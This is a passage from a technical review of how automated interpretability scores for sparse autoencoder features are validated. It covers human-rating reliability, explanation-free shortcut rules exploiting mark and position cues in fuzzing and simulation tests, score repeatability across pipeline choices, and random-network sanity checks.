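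Averaging more ratings raises the ceiling on how closely a score can match them. If one rating has reliability R₁, the average of k ratings has reliability kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]. With R₁ = 0.2, the average of nine ratings has a reliability of 0.69, and the average of 30 has a reliability of 0.88.

Noise in the ratings is a fairly mild objection because it lowers every score's correlation by the same proportion. This makes a ranking of scores less precise but doesn't favour any of them. However, collecting more ratings of the same activating passages won't fix the recall problem. The formula also holds only if people and the scorer make independent errors. If both accept the same vague wording, the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

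Some disagreement between raters comes from the explanations rather than from noise. In the *Beyond Top Activations* study, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.27 for one classifier and 0.19 for the other. The researchers attribute part of this to ambiguous tasks and poor explanations, such as MAIA's occasional "Undetermined Selectivity". If readers can't agree on what an explanation covers, the explanation is at fault, and averaging the ratings hides that.

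### Researchers as raters

Many studies, including the one on intruder detection, avoid unreliable crowd workers by having the researchers do the rating, which makes the answers more consistent. In *Beyond Top Activations*, three of the researchers had a kappa of 0.77 on the ten neurons with known labels, compared with 0.40 for crowd workers.

But agreement among two or three colleagues is weak evidence that other readers would agree. The colleagues may share conventions about what an explanation such as "formal language" covers, and they know which result would support the paper. Blinding them to the scores helps with the second problem but not the first. Crowd workers may instead favour simple explanations over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge.

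### Plausible or accurate?

Raters can also rate an explanation highly because it sounds right. Parkhamchuk and Payne give an example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2b. The automated explanation for one feature was "short substrings", but the real pattern was tokens ending in "u". If those tokens are short, the explanation fits them all, so a rater who saw only activating text would have little reason to reject it.

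The researchers checked 50 such explanations by hand against their own criteria and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was about the model's output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the long ones took 89 words to describe a pattern that they described in 14. A single human grade would combine all these faults, although an explanation can be unreadable and still accurate. Detection and fuzzing aren't designed to measure readability, so we shouldn't expect them to match such a grade closely.

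Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier. Raters who see only the strongest examples will probably prefer a neat explanation to one with the necessary qualifications.

The researchers then had interpretability experts write explanations for 27 features, using tools that let them test their own prompts and alter the features. The experts' explanations averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for the automated ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better and that the scorer couldn't apply the qualifications in them.

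At least one case supports using human ratings as the standard. The automated explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, so nearly all the activating test passages must have contained that phrase. The expert's explanation covered "so far" as well as "thus far" and "to date", but it scored only 59%. A person applying it to the same passages would almost certainly have scored higher.

The general claim is harder to accept because the experts wrote their explanations to meet the researchers' criteria, and the researchers then judged them to be better by those criteria. If outside readers had sorted the same passages using both sets of explanations, without knowing who wrote each explanation, the results would show whether the experts' explanations were more accurate or only more convincing to other experts.

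### Choosing between two explanations of one feature

Even accurate, noise-free ratings can give the wrong impression of a score if a study has only one explanation per feature, because some features are much easier to explain than others. Almost any sensible explanation of a feature that fires on one distinctive word will get high ratings and high scores, while explanations of a feature with no clear pattern will get low ones. This difference between features can by itself produce a strong correlation between ratings and scores.

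In this invented example, people rate two explanations for each of four features on a scale from 1 to 4, and they always prefer explanation 2.

| Feature | Ratings of explanations 1 and 2 | Scores of explanations 1 and 2 | Does the score pick the better one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 and 1.8 | 0.55 and 0.59 | Yes |
| B | 2.0 and 2.4 | 0.69 and 0.65 | No |
| C | 2.6 and 3.0 | 0.75 and 0.79 | Yes |
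| D | 3.2 and 3.6 | 0.89 and 0.85 | No |

Across all eight explanations, the correlation between ratings and scores is 0.94. A study that included only explanation 1 for each feature would find a correlation of 0.99. But after subtracting each feature's average rating and average score, the correlation is exactly zero, and the higher-scoring explanation is the better one half the time, as expected by chance.

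Real scores are probably not this bad, but they can rank features reliably and still be less reliable at picking the best explanation of a feature. Chen found that simulation scores from two halves of the same test data ranked features very similarly, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.89 on two data sets. But the two halves disagreed about which explanation of a feature was best 25% and 31% of the time. Random choices would disagree about half the time.

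The kind of validity a score needs depends on its use. A high correlation with human ratings across features supports using the score to find features that have no good explanation, or to compare SAEs. Choosing between two explainers, or training an explainer to improve its score, requires evidence that the score correctly ranks explanations of the same feature. For simulation, OpenAI's check with contractors comes closer to providing this evidence than a correlation across features does. For detection and fuzzing, the 81 ratings from Paulo and colleagues provide only a correlation across features.

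### Giving people the scorer's task

Having people do the same task as the scorer answers several of these objections. They read the explanation and sort the same passages into activating and non-activating. Plausible wording matters less because they don't have to judge whether the explanation is good, and their answers can reveal that the explanation is too broad. The network's activations provide the correct answers, so researchers can compare each person's accuracy with the scorer's. This would resolve cases like the "so far" explanation, because a large gap between the two accuracies would point to a fault in the scorer.

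Comparing a model's scores with human ratings validates the scorer but not the choice of passages. If all the non-activating passages were random text, people and the model would agree almost perfectly, yet both would still give the explanation "the word 'stop'" a score near 1.

People and models also need to rate under the same conditions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the model saw each set of passages with no memory of earlier ones, but people could remember previous sets for the same feature. The researchers shuffled the features to reduce this advantage, but it might still partly explain why people did better than the model.

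### What a sound validation study would contain

A study that could support using a score both to compare features and to choose explanations would need the following:

- A random sample of features, including rare ones and ones with no obvious pattern. Features chosen for their clarity would make the task too easy, and a deliberate mix of very good and very bad ones would inflate the correlation.
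- At least two explanations per feature from different explainers, plus some that the researchers have deliberately made too broad or too narrow.
- Activating passages from the whole activation range, random non-activating passages, and hard negatives such as other uses of "stop". Importance weights would let the researchers estimate accuracy on ordinary text as well.
- Several outside raters per passage, who don't know the activations, the scores or who wrote the explanation. They would sort passages first and answer a separate question about clarity afterwards. Technical features would need raters with the relevant expertise.
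- Controls with known answers, such as shuffled explanations and units whose function the researchers already know.
- Separate results for correlation across features and for how often the score picks the better explanation of one feature, along with the reliability of the ratings. The uncertainty estimates should allow for different features and different raters.

If a score picks the better explanation in 60% of pairs, a study would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the score does significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. With 100 passages for each explanation in a pair and three raters per passage, the study would need 120,000 judgements. *Beyond Top Activations* paid $0.004 per judgement for images, and at that rate the study would cost $480. Even if judging text cost ten times as much, the study would cost $4,800, which is less than Paulo and colleagues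 estimated for running detection on 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

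## Can a score be high or low for reasons unrelated to the explanation?

A score can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the explanation, though each of the following findings means less than it first seems to. In fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a rule that only counts marked tokens is correct more often than the language models that read the explanation. Scores also change a lot when researchers draw a new sample of passages, and features of an untrained network can score about as well as those of a trained one.

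### Marks that give away the answer

Chen examined how Neuronpedia's code places the marks in fuzzing tests for an SAE on GPT-2 small. A typical stored test has 20 activating and five non-activating passages, each 17 tokens long.

In an activating passage, the code marks only the tokens that reach 30% of the highest activation. In each non-activating passage, it marks random tokens, using the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weak tokens below the 30% threshold. If a typical activating passage has activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1, it gets two marks, while each non-activating passage gets four.

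Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating ones 3.6. A rule can therefore do well by using only how the test items were built, without the explanation. Chen's main rule answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly the number of marks that the code gives to non-activating passages. It never accepts a non-activating passage, and it wrongly rejects only the roughly 6% of activating passages that have that same number of marks.

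| Explanation-free rule | GPT-2 small: rule | GPT-2 small: model scorers | Gemma 2 2b: rule | Gemma 2 2b: model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts marks, knowing the non-activating number | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Counts marks, without knowing that number | 0.905 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Checks whether the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.838 | 0.730 | 0.794 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because a model scorer doesn't know how many marks the non-activating passages have. The rule in that row accepts a passage if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the same test. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the model scorers. The Gemma result is much less certain because it covers only 27 tests of 12 features, and the 95% interval for the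 rule's lead runs from −0.13 to 0.17.

The position of the marks is another cue. Neuronpedia cuts these GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token, so that token is marked in most activating passages but few non-activating ones. Accepting a passage whenever its ninth token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The accuracy is this high partly because the code resets its random number generator to the same seed, which puts the marks in the same places in every non-activating passage of a test. With new random positions for each passage, the rule would score 0.880.

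Newer code can have different cues. The current version of delphi doesn't centre its 32-token passages by default, but it always marks the 25th token of a non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so checking only that token gives a score of 0.978. SAEBench centres its passages, but its detection test shows no marks to count.

There is a simple limit on how well any rule can do from the marks alone:

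balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the share of activating passages and the share of non-activating passages whose marks have some property. About 94% of the activating GPT-2 passages have a number of marks that no non-activating passage has. With that difference of 0.94, a rule based only on marks can score 0.97. If the marks in both kinds of passage came from the same distribution, TV would be zero and no such rule could beat 0.5 on average.

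### Did the scorers use the cues?

A rule can outscore a language model even if the model doesn't use that rule. To test whether Llama 3.1 70b relied on the marks, Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one and scored everything again. The counting and ninth-token rules fell to about 0.5, as intended. Llama's score was 0.861 on the original items and changed by only −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so it evidently didn't depend on the marks.

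The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer in the stored tests. Gemini accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Passages without that mark may be harder to judge, although it would be odd for that to affect Gemini so much more than Llama.

Chen couldn't rescore Gemini 2.0 Flash because Google had retired it, so Chen tested Gemma 3 27b instead. Gemma did slightly better without the cues, whereas we would expect it to do worse if it had been relying on them. But a quarter of its replies were in the wrong format, so I wouldn't put much weight on that result.

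Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every explanation-free rule in a chosen set on the same items, and no longer does so when the scorer is given another feature's explanation. This standard guards well against shortcuts, but it is too strict for testing whether a scorer uses explanations, which swapping the explanations tests more directly. Llama fails the standard on the original items, even though removing the cues left its score unchanged.

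It is also unclear whether the cues have affected comparisons between SAEs. Chen could rescore only one pair with a published difference, two SAEs on Gemma 2 9b with about 16,000 and 131,000 features. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score 0.03 higher for the larger SAE. Removing the cues changed the difference by only 0.004, so the cues don't seem to matter for this pair. But rescoring with Llama didn't reproduce the published advantage even with the original marks, so the test can't confirm that the larger SAE is better.

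### Position and order in simulation data

Cutting passages around the strongest activation creates a similar problem for simulation. In the 500 GPT-2 features, 91.3% of the activating passages had their peak on the ninth token. A simulator that always predicts an activation of 1 there and 0 elsewhere gets an average correlation of 0.732 without using the explanation or the text.

Jev, the commercial model that Chen used as a simulator, scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on new ones in which the peak could fall anywhere. The drop could have come from losing the position cue or from the change in passage length, since the new passages were 64 tokens long instead of 17. Chen separated the two effects by cutting the same text in four ways.

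| Average simulation score | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Peak at a random position | 0.471 | 0.385 |

The drop is due to passage length, and centring makes almost no difference. A longer passage probably gives the simulator more chances to predict an activation on the wrong token. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths may therefore not be comparable, even if neither set has a position cue.

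In the data that OpenAI released, each neuron's file lists the five most strongly activating passages first and the random ones after them, so a passage's position hints at how strongly it activates the neuron. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest gets an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons.

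GPT-4 never saw this order, so it couldn't have used the cue. The comparison measures the credit that pooling gives for telling passages apart. This credit can reach 0.288 for a predictor that knows each passage's true average activation. A simulator can earn it fairly by using the explanation to recognise which passages fit.

None of this proves that existing rankings of features are wrong. Chen ranked 49 features by Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages and again on the new ones, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The ranking on Neuronpedia's passages correlated less strongly (0.51) with how well the ninth-token rule did on each feature. Correcting for noise with the attenuation formula raises 0.73 only to about 0.81, so the rankings probably differ somewhat between the two sets of passages, though passage length could be part of the reason.

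The test may also be poor at detecting harm. In a further experiment, Chen added an artificial position cue for half of the features, and the test detected no harmful effect in any of 200 attempts. But the cue raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so there may have been little harm to detect.

### A simulation test without the position cue

The new passages also provide the best evidence that simulation scores depend on the explanation. Chen ran GPT-2 small on public web text and, for nearly all of the 49 features, cut five activating passages and five random ones. Chen cut the activating passages so that the peak activation fell at a random position. Predicting an activation at the centre of every passage now scored 0.003, so the position cue was gone.

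| Simulator | With the real explanation | With another feature's explanation | Features on which the real one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

Both simulators clearly use the explanation, but the swapped explanations describe unrelated features, so swapping is an easy test. It doesn't show that simulation can distinguish a correct explanation from one that is slightly too broad. Jev also did better on average than a predictor given each passage's true average activation, which scored 0.166, but that lead was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

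Chen recommends four checks for future benchmarks:

- **Report the best explanation-free rule next to every score.** Readers can then see how much of the score someone could get without the explanation.
- **Cut passages at random positions, and keep the beginning-of-sequence token.** GPT-2 treats the first token it reads very differently from the rest. When Chen left out the special starting token, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when it was there.
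- **Draw the marks on non-activating passages from the same distribution as those on activating ones.** Copying mark patterns from activating passages of the same length is an easy way to do this.
- **Report the within-passage part of each simulation score.** This shows how well the simulator finds the right tokens once it gets no credit for recognising the right passages.

I would add the swapped-explanation test as a fifth, since it checks the scorer directly and needs no guesses about which shortcuts exist.

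### How repeatable are the scores?

A test with no cues can still give a feature a different score each time. The formula for the intraclass correlation (ICC), which came up earlier, shows how this affects reliability:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' typical scores, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's score across repeats of the procedure with something changed. If typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and repeated scores for one feature have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or higher is good. Estimates of the ICC can fall slightly below zero when features hardly differ.

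*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured the ICC for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time, using four collections of text, five random draws of activating passages, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini), and four wordings of each explanation. They also included purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations fit the explanation. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

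| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable overall, though even its stability is poor when the text or the random draw changes. Some of the instability across text collections may be legitimate, because a feature that responds to programming terms could be easy to explain on GitHub code and hard to explain on Wikipedia. This reason doesn't apply to new random draws from the same text or to paraphrases. Fuzzing's low ICC across paraphrases is especially bad, since a paraphrase is supposed to preserve the explanation's meaning.

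This doesn't directly contradict the good fuzzing results in Paulo and colleagues' study, because the two tests are quite different. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used correct and incorrect marks within strongly activating passages, with Gemini Flash as the scorer. Paulo and colleagues sampled the whole activation range and used Llama 3.1 70b.

Average fuzzing scores with Gemini Flash were about 0.55 for Pythia and 0.52 for Apertus, barely above chance. If a scorer can hardly do the task, most of the score differences between features are noise, and the ICC will be low regardless of the explanations. This is consistent with EleutherAI's earlier trouble with wrongly marked activating passages.

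As we saw earlier, the average simulation score on Pythia varied more between random draws than sampling alone can explain. The averages on Apertus followed nearly the same pattern (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, compared with 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia), even though the model and features are different. Purity shows a similar match, so something in the procedure probably changed in the same way for both models.

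These shared shifts explain only part of the low ICC. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing them would raise simulation's ICC to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

Short tests are probably another reason for the low figures. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which was about the standard deviation between features in the random-draw experiment. If all the noise came from the test passages, a test ten times as long would raise detection's ICC on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.69, by the formula for averaging ratings. But some of the noise must come from the explainer, which wrote a new explanation for each draw.

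The low ICC matters most to researchers who want to pick out individual features. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. On Pythia, the top-ten lists from detection overlapped about twice as much as expected by chance, but with around 240 features, they still shared fewer than one feature on average. When only the wording of the explanations changed, the detection lists typically shared nine of their ten features.

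### Pipeline choices and SAE designs

The researchers also compared these pipeline choices with the choice of SAE design by splitting the variation in scores among the four parts of the pipeline and the design. Design accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. Random draws accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores, and the text collection accounted for 60% and 46% of the variation in detection scores. These figures come from the paper's full results, which differ somewhat from those in its main text.

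If one team tests its SAE on Wikipedia and another uses general web text, the gap between their scores may have little to do with the SAEs. This is a strong reason not to compare scores from different papers.

This objection is weaker for comparisons within one paper. When researchers test two SAEs with the same text, explainer and scorer, many of the pipeline's effects are the same for both and cancel out. Averaging over many features also removes much of the random noise. The comparison covered only three designs, and they may be about equally easy to explain, which could partly account for design's small share.

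*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top features. Papers should also state the text collection, how they sampled passages, the number of draws, and the explainer. Checking that the explanations stay similar isn't enough, because explanations from different draws usually had similar meanings even when their scores were far apart.

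### Features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether features must come from a trained network to score well. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. Some of the random versions were the original models before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of a similar size. They did this both with and without keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.

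They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored the features' explanations by fuzzing, reporting the results as AUROC. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each token's input was fresh random noise, so even two uses of the same word had unrelated inputs.

The result makes sense because a random network still processes the same token in a fairly consistent way, even though it can't understand text. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on the word "stop" and nothing else. For that feature, the explanation "the word 'stop'" is correct and deserves its high score.

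Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on "stop", "halt", "quit" and "end" has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way.

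So the fuzzing scores were right about the explanations, but they didn't measure whether the SAE had found something the network learned, which is what many researchers care about. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score is not enough to show that they learn something.

Bricken and colleagues, however, found that scores did separate trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia model than for the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models got bigger.

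The fuzzing test items came from a pipeline based on delphi, so they may have had mark cues like those Chen found. If the scorer, a version of Llama 3.1 70b, had relied on such cues, it should have scored well above chance on the control too. Its near-chance score there supports the finding that Llama doesn't use them.

Chen also cites *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026), in which SAEs with random feature directions scored close to ordinary trained ones. This more directly challenges using these scores to choose between SAEs, because it changes the SAE and not the underlying network. But a random direction can still respond to recognisable text, and its explanation may then be accurate. A researcher trying to show that a new SAE is better should include both kinds of random baseline and report how many high-scoring features respond to more than a single token.

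### Explanations made wrong on purpose

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses two sanity checks to test whether a metric's score falls when a correct explanation is made wrong. One makes the explanation too narrow by removing half of the inputs it covers, and the other makes it too broad by adding random inputs until it covers twice as many. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in each check.

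The table shows what happens to a perfect explanation of a feature that fires on 0.1% of passages. The score starts at 1 in every case.

| Metric | Explanation covers half of the right passages | Explanation covers twice as many passages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
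| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Plain accuracy fails both checks because in nearly all passages the feature is inactive and the explanation correctly predicts this. The metrics that passed were Pearson correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs covered by both the feature and the explanation by the number covered by either.

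One objection is that real explanations don't go wrong by covering random inputs. A more realistic mistake is naming too broad a category, such as "animals" when the unit responds only to dogs. The researchers repeated the check with broader categories of this kind and found nearly the same results.

A better defence of balanced accuracy is that it fails to penalise an explanation for wrongly covering extra inputs only when the feature is rare. For units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall penalised this error. Researchers can get a similar effect for a rare feature by adding hard negatives to the test.

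Changing the metric without changing the passages would not help much, because even F1 and Pearson correlation can't penalise a mistake that doesn't appear in the test passages. If an explanation wrongly covers one passage in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake. Scoring that many would use up most of the compute that a simpler test saves. A few dozen well-chosen hard negatives could catch the same mistake.
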